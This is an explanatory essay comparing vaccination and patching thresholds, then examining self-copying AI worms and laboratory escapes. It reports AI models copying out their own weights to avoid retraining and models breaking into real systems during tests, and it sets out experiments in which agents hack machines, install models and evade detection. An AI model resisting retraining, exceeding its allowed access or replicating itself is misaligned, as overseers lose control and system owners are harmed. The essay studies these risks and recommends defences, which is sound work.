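| Polio vaccine, American kindergartners, 2025–26 | 83%, or 91% with strong clustering | 92.4% |
| Patch against Code Red, 2001 | 98% | About 60% when the worm returned after 11 days |
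| Patch against NotPetya at one organisation, 2017 | Impossible, because the worm also used stolen logins | 97% |
| Heartbleed patch, popular websites, 2014 | No threshold, because the flaw couldn't carry a worm | 87–94% after two months |
| Flaws that attackers were already using, 2025 | Depends on the attack; 99.6% for a worm like Slammer | Organisations fully fixed 26% of them |

The measles threshold comes from the critical coverage formula, with an R0 of 15 and a vaccine that is 97% effective after two doses. Health agencies usually quote a round 95%. The Code Red threshold is based on the assumption that a machine stays infected for a day. At the worm's early rate of 1.8 new infections an hour, that gives an R0 of 43. The vaccination figures cover only children, but a population's immunity also depends on how many older people have had the vaccine or the disease.

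### Measles in 2025 and 2026

UNICEF's *Global childhood immunization coverage inches forward despite conflict and hesitancy* (2026) reports joint estimates with WHO that 84% of children received a first dose of measles vaccine in 2025 and 77% received a second. One dose is 93% effective and two are 97%, so about 81% of these children are immune. In an evenly mixed population with that level of immunity, each case of measles would infect nearly three other people. Fifty-seven countries reported large or disruptive outbreaks in 2025.

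Measles vaccination coverage varies widely between countries. Only 66% of children in low-income countries got a first dose in 2024, according to the Measles & Rubella Partnership's *Global Measles Immunization Coverage Data*. Coverage can also change quickly. In 2025, first-dose coverage rose by 22 percentage points in Sudan, despite the war there, and fell by 23 points in Bosnia and Herzegovina.

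Refusal is only one reason children miss measles vaccination. Measles & Rubella Partnership's *First-Dose Measles Vaccination Coverage Plateaued in 2025 as Second-Dose Drop-Out Rates Persisted* reports that 20.8 million children missed the first dose. UNICEF's figures imply that 13.5 million of them had received no vaccines, and more than half of such children live in fragile or war-torn places. The other 7.3 million had started routine vaccinations but dropped out, so health services had already reached about a third of the children who missed the measles vaccine.

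Measles has also returned to countries that had eliminated it. The Pan American Health Organization (PAHO), WHO's regional office for the Americas, withdraws a country's elimination status when the same strain has circulated there for at least 12 months. Canada lost its status in November 2025, so the whole region lost its status too (PAHO, 2025). The United States, Mexico and Bolivia followed on 17 November 2026, according to Xinhua's *U.S., Mexico, Bolivia lose measles elimination status* (2026).

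PAHO (2026) recorded 14,891 measles cases in the Americas in 2025, including 6,428 in Mexico, 5,436 in Canada and 2,242 in the United States. 7 News Belize's *PAHO Revokes Measles-Elimination Status for US, Mexico, and Bolivia Amid Regional Surge* (2026) gives PAHO's count by 13 November 2026 as 58,213 cases and 82 deaths. But Canada has stopped the outbreak that led to the loss of its measles-elimination status.

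The United States had more than 5,400 measles cases and ten deaths in 2026 by mid-November (Contagion Live's *Reports Say US Loses Measles Elimination Status After 26 Years* (2026)). That is its worst year since 1991, but only about one case for every 60,000 people. Most Americans are still immune, even though vaccination coverage is slightly below the threshold.

Measles vaccine coverage among American kindergartners fell from 95.2% in the 2019–20 school year to 92.4% in 2025–26, according to Georgetown CCF's *New CDC Data Shows Increase in Vaccine Exemptions* (2026). The share without the vaccine rose by more than half, from 4.8% to 7.6%. In an evenly mixed population with the same coverage at every age, this change would raise R from about 1.1 to 1.6.

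### A school where 17% had their vaccinations

Coverage varies widely around the American average, both between and within states. Among kindergartners, it ranges from 75.2% in Idaho to 98.9% in West Virginia, according to Axios' *Kindergarten vaccine exemptions rose in 2025-2026* (2026). In Utah, which had over 500 measles cases in a year, several counties are below 80%, according to Samantaroy's *US Stands To Lose Measles Elimination Status* (2026).

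Such gaps can allow measles outbreaks, as in the north-west of South Carolina. In Spartanburg County, 88.9% of students had all the required school vaccinations, a few points below the national figure for measles. At one school in the surrounding region, 17% did (ABC News (2026)). With an R0 of 15, R is about 2 at the county's coverage and more than 12 at the school's. The true values are probably somewhat lower, because some students who lacked another required vaccine would have had the one for measles.

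The South Carolina measles outbreak lasted from October 2025 to March 2026 and infected 997 people, 940 of them in Spartanburg County. The South Carolina Department of Public Health's *DPH Announces End to Measles Outbreak in Upstate at 997 Cases* (2026) reports that 932 of the patients were unvaccinated and only 46 had received at least one dose. So the roughly nine in ten local students who were vaccinated were mostly safe, even though measles spread quickly among the rest.

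Many families then changed their minds. People in Spartanburg County got 3,788 more doses of the vaccine than a year earlier, nearly double the number. Schools asked 874 students to quarantine. The vaccination campaign did a lot to end the outbreak, experts told ABC News, but it would have done more good if it had happened in September.

Pennsylvania had over 1,350 measles cases in 2026 by late October, more than a third of them in Lancaster County, which has the country's largest Amish population. Community leaders consider this a big undercount, because many of the sick never see a doctor. In ABC News' *As a measles outbreak hits Pennsylvania Amish country* (2026), Allen Hoover, an Old Order Mennonite who used to run a local medical centre, said that most people who had skipped vaccination weren't against it. Their families had never done it and had been fine. These parents weren't counting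 on their neighbours' immunity, so they weren't quite free-riding, and their habit may be easier to change than a firm objection. Small local clinics have given about 450 measles shots.

### How quickly owners patched Heartbleed

Heartbleed was a flaw in OpenSSL, software that many websites used to encrypt their connections. It let anyone on the internet read parts of a server's memory, which might contain passwords or encryption keys. It didn't let an attacker run code on the server, so a worm couldn't spread through it. But it is a useful test of how fast owners can patch, because it was easy to fix and widely reported.

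Durumeric, Kasten and colleagues (2014), in *The Matter of Heartbleed*, scanned the million most popular websites for two months after the Heartbleed bug was announced on 7 April 2014. They estimated that 24 to 55% of the sites that used encryption were vulnerable at first. The figure was 11.5% two days after the announcement and 3.1% by 4 June. Owners had fixed at least half of the vulnerable sites in two days and 87 to 94% in two months.

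The biggest sites patched fastest. At least 44 of the top 100 had been vulnerable, and only five still were after 22 hours. Attackers made their first attempts within a day of the announcement.

Patching then almost stopped. Constantin (2014) reported that owners had fixed almost 300,000 servers in the first month but only about 9,000 in the next, leaving about 300,000 still vulnerable. The owners of the remaining servers evidently weren't going to patch them soon, or at all.

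Suppose those 300,000 servers had shared a flaw that a worm could use. The spread of a worm that guesses addresses depends on how many vulnerable machines remain, however many others have the patch. At Code Red's speed, with each machine infected for a day, R falls below 1 only when fewer than about 8,300 vulnerable machines remain on the whole internet. One of the most successful patching efforts on record would therefore have left about 36 times too many.

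### Patching since then

Less famous flaws get less attention. The American cybersecurity agency CISA keeps a catalogue of flaws that attackers are known to have used, which organisations ought to fix first. Verizon's annual report on data breaches looked at more than 13,000 organisations in 2025. They had fully fixed only 26% of the critical flaws in the catalogue, down from 38% a year earlier, according to the news site CyberScoop. The median time to a full fix rose from 32 days to 43.

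The 26% understates protection, because an organisation that has patched all but one of its machines doesn't count as having fully fixed the flaw. The decline is harder to dismiss. Verizon's researchers blame the number of flaws, which often leaves too little time to patch them all. Abbasi (2026), in *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR*, likewise writes that defenders are working harder than ever and still falling behind. Abbasi's employer, Qualys, sells tools for managing flaws, so it has a reason to stress the problem, but it also supplied Verizon with over a billion patching records.

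A 43-day patching delay would have been just short enough for WannaCry, which arrived 59 days after Microsoft's patch, but it is much too long for an attack that starts within a day or a week of a patch's release.

### Machines that nobody patches

Some machines go unpatched because no patch exists. Durumeric and colleagues identified 74 kinds of device and software package with the Heartbleed flaw in OpenSSL, including printers, security cameras, firewalls and a payment system for pizza shops. The maker of an old camera may have stopped supporting it or gone out of business, and the owner may not know that the camera contains OpenSSL.

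Other machines have no obvious owner. Somebody sets up a server for a project, the project ends, and the server keeps running in a cupboard or a rented data centre. Some owners know about the flaw but can't easily fix it. A factory may run its controllers day and night and be reluctant to stop them, and a hospital may need the manufacturer's approval before it changes the software on a scanner. Owners can sometimes put such a machine behind a firewall instead, but the firewall no longer protects it once something gets inside.

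Ignorance is the easiest of these problems to fix. Three weeks after the Heartbleed announcement, Durumeric and colleagues started contacting the operators of about 150,000 still-vulnerable servers. They sent the notices in two waves so that they could compare operators who had been told with those who hadn't yet. A notice raised the rate of patching by 47%. That is a large effect for a message from a stranger, although most operators had presumably heard of Heartbleed already.

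Most phones and web browsers now install patches automatically unless somebody stops them, so a manufacturer's decision covers millions of devices at once. With Heartbleed, too, a few companies' decisions protected many machines. More than half of the vulnerable servers were in ten networks, most of which belonged to hosting companies and cloud providers. When a few of these companies patched their machines on 22 and 23 April, the share of encrypted servers with the flaw fell from 4.6% to 2.6% in a single day. It took six more weeks to fall to 1.9%.

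Attackers can also spread malware through automatic updates, as NotPetya's creators did, so owners of important machines have some reason to test each update first, which brings back part of the delay. Most home users and small firms will either update automatically or not update at all, and for them installing the manufacturer's updates is much less risky.

### AI finds flaws faster than people fix them

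Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026) reports that more than 100,000 software flaws had been recorded in 2026 by mid-November, over twice the total for 2025. The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. Attackers still use only about 1.4% of known flaws, but because the total has doubled, so has the number that owners have to patch urgently.

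Somebody has to write a patch before anyone can install it, and for open-source software that often means a few volunteers. Anthropic's Project Glasswing, which started in April 2026, uses the company's Mythos model to look for flaws in important software, and Anthropic keeps a public ledger of what it reports to open-source projects. In early November the ledger listed 217 flaws as fixed and another 4,866 that Anthropic had reported to maintainers (Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*), a fix rate of about 4%.

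VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) gives a harsher assessment, counting nearly 12,000 new findings since September against 15 new fixes. It also reports that the maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, had rejected 19 of 34 published reports. Mistaken reports take up time that maintainers could have spent on real flaws.

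Part of this criticism seems unfair. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), a German analysis, notes that the ledger covers only open-source software, so it leaves out flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find and quietly fix in their own products. The numbers have also improved. By the end of November, Anthropic had confirmed patches for 629 of 5,087 flaws, or about 12%, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026). Either maintainers patched many flaws that month or the ledger was catching up with older fixes.

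Anthropic also says it has fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems. Many of those may have been trivial, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable. Still, it is much easier to fix a flaw when the organisation that finds it also controls the software. Anthropic plans to introduce a 30-day disclosure period for serious flaws in January 2027. This should put pressure on maintainers, but if it means publishing details after 30 days even without a patch, attackers will sometimes see the details before a patch exists.

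These flaws were in the software before AI found them, and nobody can patch a flaw that nobody knows about. If defenders find most of them first, software will eventually be safer. But once a flaw is published, attackers can try to use it against any machine whose owner hasn't installed the fix.

### The PHP emergency

A real test of patching began on 21 October 2026, when the developers of PHP, a programming language that runs an estimated 70% of websites, released emergency fixes for two critical flaws. Security researchers had found the flaws in audits that used OpenAI and Google models, according to The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (2026).

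Word had leaked early, and many people feared that attackers with AI would be faster than the fixes. TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026) reports that the BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites. This gave unpatched servers some protection, because an attacker can't easily break into a server that refuses the connection. It also kept out ordinary readers, so it is practical for days but not for months.

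By 26 October, attackers had broken into a researcher's deliberately vulnerable decoy servers, but nobody had reported mass exploitation (SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*, 2026). The absence of reported mass attacks is encouraging, and may well be due to the rush to patch and restrict access. Five days is a short time, however, and WannaCry's flaw had not been mass exploited five days after its patch either. The break-ins also show that attackers needed five days at most to get a working attack, about a ninth of the median time that organisations in Verizon's data took to fix a flaw.

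### How contagious a threat can real uptake stop?

Rearranging the critical coverage formula gives the highest R0 at which a given level of uptake can prevent sustained spread, assuming even mixing. The vaccine rows below use the effectiveness of the measles vaccine, which is better than most.

| Uptake | Highest R0 it could stop |
|---|---|
| Measles vaccine in low-income countries (66% with a first dose) | Under 3 |
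| Measles vaccine worldwide (84% and 77%) | About 5 |
| American kindergartners (92.4%) | About 10 |
| Heartbleed patch after two months (87–94%) | 8 to 18 |
| West Virginia's kindergartners (98.9%) | About 25 |

Worldwide uptake would be enough for something like the original coronavirus, with an R0 of 2.57, if an equally good vaccine had existed beforehand and people everywhere had taken it up at the average rate. It isn't enough for measles, and no coverage figure in the table comes close to what Slammer's R0 of 250 would require.

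The lower figures depend heavily on free supply. The share of the world's children with two doses of measles vaccine rose from 17% in 2000 to 77% in 2025, largely because governments and donors paid for it. In 2025 poorer countries immunised a record 73 million children with vaccines supported by Gavi, an international fund (Gavi's *Strong progress in lower-income countries underscores need for sustained investment in immunisation* (2026)). Free supply and ordinary persuasion together seem to achieve the coverage needed for an R0 of up to about 5, at least where clinics are open and parents can get to them.

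Raising coverage much higher has usually required a rule or a default. American states require vaccination for school, so their coverage isn't really voluntary. West Virginia has traditionally allowed exemptions only for medical reasons, while Idaho lets parents opt out much more easily. The two states differ in other ways, but the gap of nearly 24 percentage points between them is hard to explain without the rules. Georgetown CCF also found that non-medical exemptions accounted for the entire national rise in exemptions since 2019.

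States could raise recorded measles coverage considerably without tightening the rules. About 280,000 American kindergartners had no record of a full course of measles vaccine in 2025–26, but only about 155,000 had an exemption from any vaccine, according to CDC's *Vaccination Coverage and Exemptions among Kindergartners* (2024, updated August 2026). At least 125,000 children were therefore in school with neither the paperwork nor an exemption, though some have surely had the vaccine and lost the record. If schools followed up every one of them, recorded coverage would reach about 96%, roughly the threshold for measles, even if no parent gave up an exemption.

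## What can self-copying AI agents do, and does patching stop them?

The patching figures above mostly count how many owners fixed one flaw. They are a good guide to how a network would cope with an ordinary worm, which depends on that flaw, but an AI worm can try another attack if the first fails. In 2026, three research teams had AI agents spread a working model from machine to machine on test networks. All three teams made the targets easy to attack in some way. AI agents have broken into systems and out of test environments, but *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* (Sourbut, 2026) describes a full escape from human control as still hypothetical in October 2026.

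### Five steps to a working copy

To spread without help, an AI agent has to get computing power, get a model's weights, start a working copy, and keep that copy running, and the copy then has to do the same. If any step fails, that chain of copies ends. The difficulty depends partly on the model. An agent only has to transfer a file to get the weights of an open-weight model. A commercial model's weights are stored on its developer's servers, so an agent running on that model would have to steal them.

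METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, named this set of skills autonomous replication and adaptation in 2023. The agents it tested at the time could do only the easiest tasks. In 2024 METR described a threat it called rogue replication, in which agents acquire resources and evade attempts to shut them down.

Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues (2025) then built RepliBench, a set of 86 tasks that covers every step except repetition. They tested five leading models and found no credible threat of self-replication, although the models succeeded at many of the parts. In 15 of the 20 groups of tasks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries. But RepliBench scored each skill separately, and a model that completes each of five steps 80% of the time will complete all five only about a third of the time.

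### Ability and inclination

If people launch an AI worm on purpose, only its ability to copy itself matters much, because they can choose an open-weight model, tell it to spread and train away any refusals. An agent that spread on its own initiative would also have to be inclined to copy itself, and if it ran on a commercial model, it would have to get past the developer's security. A deliberate release will therefore probably come first.

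The evidence is mixed on whether AI agents are inclined to copy themselves. Air and colleagues cite an experiment by Greenblatt and colleagues (2024), who trained Claude 3 Opus on documents indicating that its developer would retrain it to comply with harmful requests. The model then copied out its own weights in 35 to 80% of trials, compared with 0.5% without that training. Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that more than half of the models they tested tried to replicate when given access to a group of servers and put under pressure to keep a service running. But both experiments gave the models a reason to copy themselves. Britain's AI Security Institute saw no spontaneous attempts in its own tests, although models' success at replication tasks rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025.

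An agent can also do damage outside a test without trying to escape. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into real computer systems during security tests. Anthropic had told the models they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misunderstanding with a partner had left the test environments online, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). The models treated the real systems as part of the exercise. If researchers made the same mistake while testing replication, an agent might copy itself onto real systems because it took them to be part of the test.

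### Four in five against soft targets

Air and colleagues at Palisade Research gave each agent a target machine running a small web application with one flaw. The agent had to find the flaw, take over the machine, copy a model and its supporting software to it, and start the model. A run counted as a success if the new copy answered requests.

Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, succeeded in 29 of 36 runs (81%), excluding four runs in which it refused. Opus 4, released nine months earlier, succeeded in 2 of 36 (6%). OpenAI's models improved from 0% with GPT-5 to 33% with GPT-5.4, although GPT-5.4 refused in more than half of its runs. None of these models can access its own weights, so they installed an open-weight model, Qwen3.5-122B, rather than copies of themselves.

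The open-weight models copied themselves less reliably. Qwen3.5-122B succeeded in 19% of counted runs, and the much smaller Qwen3.6-27B in 33%. In a test the researchers ran only once, the smaller model spread from Canada to India, with each copy passing the original prompt to the next. In separate tests with the larger model, the success rate was 9% for a copy attacking a second machine and 6% for one attacking a third.

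Such low rates don't rule out an outbreak. For an AI worm,

R = machines each copy attacks × chance that an attack produces another working copy

To produce one new copy on average, a copy must attack about 17 similar machines if its success rate is 6%, or three if it is 33%. Slammer spread even though nearly all of its attempts failed. But each of those attempts took a fraction of a millisecond, while Qwen3.6-27B took about 54 minutes per machine.

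Few machines are both vulnerable to a worm and able to run its model, and this shortage is a tighter limit. The tests avoided it by giving the agents the address of a suitable target. The targets also had no firewall, no limit on repeated attempts and no software to detect intruders. Each application stored the login details for its own machine where the agent could find them, which real applications rarely do.

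### A week on a network of 33 machines

Guan and colleagues tested their worm on something closer to an office network, with 33 machines including Linux servers, Windows computers and small internet-connected devices. They gave the machines weaknesses that are common in real companies, then ran the worm 15 times, leaving it alone for seven days each time. On average, it took control of 23.1 machines and copied itself to 20.4 of them, or 62% of the network. The longest chain of copies had seven generations.

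The worm's language model was small enough to run on a single data-centre graphics processor. Models of that size had done badly in earlier hacking tests, but Guan and colleagues suspected that they lacked knowledge more than reasoning ability. So they wrote software that divided each attack into small steps and gave the model the technical information it needed for each. The model's separate roles included proposing a plan, checking it against what had already failed and judging whether the attack was making progress (Clark, 2026, *Import AI 467*). Testing a model on its own can therefore underestimate what an attacker could do with it.

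Individual attacks often failed. Clark gives success rates of about 80% for detecting a weakness, 53% for exploiting it and 88% for copying the worm across, or about 37% for all three steps together. The worm still reached more than 37% of the network because its copies worked independently and would retry machines that other copies had failed to infect.

Three of the flaws the worm used became public in 2026, after the model's training had ended. The worm worked out how to attack them by reading the published security warnings. Three flaws is a small sample, but the finding matters because the organisations in Verizon's data took a median of 43 days to fix a flaw that attackers were already using. A worm that can turn a warning into an attack within days would be able to use the flaw for most of that time.

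The researchers chose the weaknesses, so the 62% is not an estimate of what would happen at a real company. The real figure could be lower, but it could also be higher, because they deliberately gave the worm no means of hiding or covering its tracks, which a criminal would include.

### Television boxes as hosts

Both of those worms needed at least some machines with data-centre hardware. In October, two researchers at Anthropic examined whether a worm could run without such hardware (Zhou and Freeman, 2026, *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*). They bought 15 off-brand Android TV boxes at about $55 each. No single box had enough memory for the 26-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 4, so they ran one piece of the model on each. The model produced 0.39 tokens (words or parts of words) a second, so a thousand tokens, or a page or two of text,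 would take about 43 minutes. The researchers set up the boxes themselves, so the experiment showed only that the hardware can run such a model.

They tested spread separately, on eight cloud computers set up to behave like Android devices. GLM-5.2, a large open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, had to find the devices, copy an eight-billion-parameter model to each and get it running. According to 华尔街见闻's *Claude团队又搞事* (2026), a Chinese news report, GLM-5.2 reached all eight devices in four of five trials and seven in the other. Models with 30 billion parameters or fewer could do many of the steps but made mistakes when they had to do them all in sequence.

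Small models were already good at getting a model to run on unfamiliar hardware, one of the harder steps in self-copying. A nine-billion-parameter model managed it on eight of nine types of device. When each copy left notes for later ones, the success rate at this step rose from 45% in the first generation to as much as 84% in later ones, Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*. Unlike a virus, an AI worm can therefore directly pass on what it has learned, without changing its weights.

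Extrapolating from the past rate of improvement, Zhou and Freeman expect small models to match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026. They admit that "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator" (quoted in Saxton, 2026, *A language model on the computer that runs my lights*). Saxton put a far smaller model, with one billion parameters, in charge of three devices at home. It soon tried to switch on a garage light that wasn't on its list and didn't exist.

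A worm on such devices would spread slowly, with the number infected doubling every few days, and would have little computing power. The Kimwolf botnet, a network of hijacked devices, once included more than two million machines, most of them off-brand TV boxes. If an AI worm took over that many, they would have the combined power of about 40 of Nvidia's H100 chips, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic says small AI models may soon copy themselves onto smart devices*. That is a tiny fraction of what a large AI company uses, but at 15 boxes per copy, it would be enough to run about 133,000 slow copies of the model in homes where nobody is looking for them.

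### Why fixing one flaw is no longer enough

A machine is safe from an AI worm only if its owner has fixed every flaw that the worm can find and exploit. Suppose owners fix each flaw on 97% of machines, independently of the others. The share of machines with all n flaws fixed is then 0.97^n, which falls quickly as n grows.

| Flaws the worm can use | Machines fully fixed, if owners fix each flaw on 97% | Highest R0 this could stop | Machines fully fixed, if owners fix each flaw on 90% | Highest R0 this could stop |
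|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97% | 33 | 90% | 10 |
| 5 | 86% | 7 | 59% | 2.4 |
| 10 | 74% | 3.8 | 35% | 1.5 |
| 20 | 54% | 2.2 | 12% | 1.1 |

So a level of patching that would stop an ordinary worm with an R0 of 30 wouldn't stop an AI worm with an R0 of 4 if the AI worm could exploit any of ten flaws. The table is somewhat too pessimistic, because an owner who fixes one flaw usually fixes others, and because a worm will miss some of the flaws that remain. But if careful owners fix everything, the neglected machines will tend to be in the same networks, where a worm can spread easily among them.

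Patching some of a machine's flaws may still slow an AI worm down, since the worm has to try more attacks before one works. That is often enough to stop a human attacker, because a criminal who pays for each attempt will move on to an easier victim. Being better protected than other machines helps much less against a worm that runs on stolen computers, because further attempts cost the attacker nothing and the worm can attack the other machines as well.

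Guan and colleagues conclude that AI worms change who is at risk. Until now, attackers could either hire experts to study one valuable target or release a worm that was cheap per victim but relied on a few fixed flaws. An AI worm combines the experts' flexibility with the worm's low cost. A dentist's office that was never worth an expert's time could therefore face an attack designed for its own computers.

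### Defences that don't depend on the flaw

Separating networks works against an AI worm for the same reason it worked against NotPetya. It lowers R by reducing the number of machines each copy can attack, whatever flaws those machines have. If a copy eventually takes over 62% of the machines it can reach, as in the tests by Guan and colleagues, R is about 6 when each copy can reach ten new machines and about 0.6 when it can reach one. Guan and colleagues recommend isolating networks and adopting "zero trust", in which a machine doesn't accept a connection merely because it comes from inside the company.

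Defenders can also block attacks that rely on stolen logins. In most of the runs by Air and colleagues where the agent took control of the target, it used a flaw in the web application to find a username and password, then logged in with them. Keeping those details out of the application, or revoking them before the agent used them, would have stopped these attacks. Neither measure would have stopped every attack, because one type of flaw let the agent run commands on the machine without logging in.

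Defenders can also fix the most common weaknesses first. Zhou and Freeman's test devices had a debugging connection that accepted commands from anybody. A manufacturer could secure millions of devices against this by requiring a password or switching the connection off before sale. For weaknesses that are harder to spot, Guan and colleagues suggest adapting their own worm to find and patch flaws before an attacker finds them. This would help with the problem in the table, because an agent that looks for every way into a machine tests its safety better than a list of installed patches does.

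Machines with powerful graphics processors deserve particular attention. In the worm that Guan and colleagues built, small devices had to send their queries to a captured machine that could run the model. An office network may have few such machines, and cleaning all of them would leave the worm on the small devices with no model to direct it. These machines are therefore a kind of hub, though a worm would depend on them less if it could pool the memory of cheap devices, as Zhou and Freeman did with their TV boxes.

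A slow worm also gives defenders more time to disconnect infected machines. If infections double every T days without any response, each infected device produces about 0.69/T new infections a day, so R falls below 1 if defenders disconnect the average device within about 1.44 × T days. That is a little over four days for a worm that doubles every three days, but about 12 seconds for Slammer, which had a measured doubling time of 8.5 seconds. Stanciuc mentions that internet providers could notice large files passing between devices that don't normally communicate, and then quarantine those customers. If nobody responded, a worm with a three-day doubling time would spread from one infected TV box to about 20,000 in 43 days.

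### What the sceptics get right

Sceptics have four main objections to the AI replication experiments: the files are huge, moving them attracts attention, few machines can run the models, and the test targets were too easy. In Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, experts said that moving hundreds of gigabytes around a monitored company network would probably create a lot of suspicious traffic. One of them thought anything as powerful as Anthropic's Mythos needs too much computing power to feasibly replicate itself. In Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply*, security specialist Jamieson O'Reilly criticised Palisade's targets for their weak security.

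The October results weaken the objections about file size and hardware. Qwen3.5-122B took up about 119 gigabytes, whereas an eight-billion-parameter model stored at four bits per parameter takes up about 4 gigabytes and can run on cheap devices. The October results don't suggest that a model as powerful as Mythos could spread this way, but a worm only has to be good enough to break into the next device.

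The objection about traffic is still partly right. Four gigabytes is a lot for a TV box to send to a stranger's TV box, but households don't have security staff to notice it. In companies, a worm might be hard to tell apart from ordinary work. Air and colleagues found that their agents used several methods to copy files, and that some chose to download the model from Hugging Face, a public website for sharing AI models, as many engineers do every day. Each replication took 30 to 60 minutes, while companies took a median of ten days to detect an intruder, according to a 2024 industry report cited in the paper.

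The October tests don't answer the objection about easy targets. Gregory Kurtzer, the founder of Rocky Linux, pointed out that the researchers' own software had launched the agents, that their instructions told them to spread, and that the targets required no login. He called the experiment "engineered to succeed". The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026) adds that the controlling model did not run on the infected devices. These are fair descriptions of the test. GLM-5.2 installed a small model on eight open devices. That falls well short of showing that a small model could break into a locked device and, from there, into another. Zhou and Freeman themselves treat their success rates as an upper bound.

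But AI models are getting better at the skipped step, breaking in. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, by Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), reports that GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, can build complete attacks on software by itself. It also reports that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards in 64 to 100% of simulated tests. GLM-5.3 is probably too large to run on a few TV boxes, so a worm would still need better hosts or a smaller model with similar skills.

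The best remaining reason for doubt is that the tests had no defenders. An agent that succeeds four times in five unopposed might do much worse against a security team that could block its connections, change passwords and wipe its copies. Until somebody runs that experiment, any estimate of R for an AI worm in a well-defended company is largely guesswork. The tests are more realistic for neglected home devices, which usually have no defender.

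### Replication is no longer a trigger for safeguards

Anthropic's safety policy originally listed autonomous replication among the abilities that would require ASL-3, a stricter level of safeguards. A 2024 revision made it a "checkpoint" that didn't require those safeguards, and the 2026 version removed it from the ASL-3 thresholds. OpenAI also moved replication from the abilities it tracks to a research category, so it no longer affects whether the company can release a model. Air and colleagues, who describe these changes, don't give the companies' reasons.

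There is a reasonable case for dropping the threshold, because copying does little harm unless an agent can also break into computers or do something dangerous once it is there, and companies can test for those abilities directly. But without the threshold, companies have less reason to test whether a model can put all the steps together, and Anthropic dropped it in the same year that one of its models reached 81%. Restoring it would address only part of the problem, because a company's policy applies only to its own models, and in all three of the 2026 experiments the agents left an open-weight model running on the computers they broke into.

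## How often do replicating agents escape by accident?

The researchers in those experiments launched their AI agents on purpose, inside networks they controlled. Biologists also take strict precautions with dangerous viruses, and the viruses still sometimes escape. Scientists have recorded hundreds of laboratory infections since 2000, and as far as anyone knows, nearly all spread to a few contacts at most. But in 1995 a virus escaped from an Australian trial and crossed the continent, and the flu that spread around the world in 1977 probably came from a laboratory or a vaccine trial.

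### Smallpox, SARS and foot-and-mouth disease

In August 1978, ten months after the last natural case of smallpox, Janet Parker, a medical photographer at the University of Birmingham, caught the disease. She worked a floor above a laboratory that studied the virus but seems never to have entered the lab. How the virus reached her is still conjecture, according to *High-risk human-caused pathogen exposure events from 1975-2016* (Manheim and Lewis, 2022). Parker died that September. Health officials quarantined about 500 people, and the only other person to fall ill was her mother, who survived.

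SARS escaped several times in the year after the 2003 epidemic ended. *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks* (Dhawan, Pan-ngum and colleagues, 2026) describes six people who caught it in laboratories. In Singapore, a student was working with West Nile virus samples that also contained SARS. In Taiwan, a researcher cleaned up leaking waste in a hurry, without the right protective equipment, and then flew to a conference. The other four were at one institute in Beijing. One of them, a student who didn't work with SARS, went home by train while ill and infected her mother, who died, and a nurse. The nurse infected five more people.

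The other five laboratory infections led to no further cases, roughly as one would expect from a disease that spreads as unevenly as SARS. With an R0 of 3 and a k of 0.16, six separate chains would all die out by chance about 19% of the time. But the authorities also intervened, officially quarantining 747 people in Beijing alone.

In August 2007, foot-and-mouth disease appeared on a cattle farm in Surrey, near Pirbright, the only site in Britain authorised to store the virus. The strain dated from 1967 and no longer circulated anywhere, but a vaccine maker at Pirbright was growing it in large quantities. A damaged waste pipe had leaked the virus into the ground, and floodwater and construction vehicles probably carried contaminated mud to the farms. People on the site had long known that the pipes were in bad condition. Officials declared the outbreak over too early, and a second cluster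 followed in September. The virus infected 278 animals on eight premises, and the outbreak cost about £200 million. An outbreak in 2001, which had reached dozens of farms before anyone noticed it, cost many times more.

### The rabbit virus that crossed Australia

In 1995, Australian government scientists were testing a calicivirus that kills most adult rabbits within days, hoping to use it to control the country's wild rabbits. The tests took place in a quarantine compound on Wardang Island, a few kilometres off the coast of South Australia. Around September the virus escaped from the pens. It reached the mainland by October, probably carried by flies, and spread across much of southern Australia over the following year.

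Almost all the conditions favoured this escape. Australia had hundreds of millions of rabbits, most without immunity, and nobody could trace a rabbit's contacts or stop the flies. In some dry regions the virus killed up to 95% of rabbits. It killed fewer in cool, wet districts, where many already had partial immunity from a harmless relative of the virus. The government gave up on containment and authorised deliberate releases in 1996. In 1997 New Zealand decided against importing the virus, so some farmers smuggled it in and spread it themselves.

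### The flu of 1977

In 1977 a strain of H1N1 flu that had disappeared from people two decades earlier reappeared in China and the Soviet Union, then spread around the world. Its genes closely matched strains from 1949 and 1950. A flu virus that circulates for 27 years accumulates many mutations, so this one had probably been frozen for most of that time. Many samples were also sensitive to temperature, a trait researchers select for when they make live vaccines. The illness was mild and mainly affected people under 21, who had never been exposed to the strain.

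Chinese and Soviet virologists denied there had been an accident. Other scientists suggested that the virus had lain dormant in an animal, and a 2006 paper reported a similar virus in meltwater from Siberian lakes. But Dhawan and colleagues note that the meltwater strain also came from a laboratory.

Manheim and Lewis consider it nearly certain that people introduced the virus, but how they did so is still disputed. It could have been a laboratory accident, a live vaccine that still caused infections, or a deliberate release. Only a deliberate release requires an attacker, and it has the least direct evidence.

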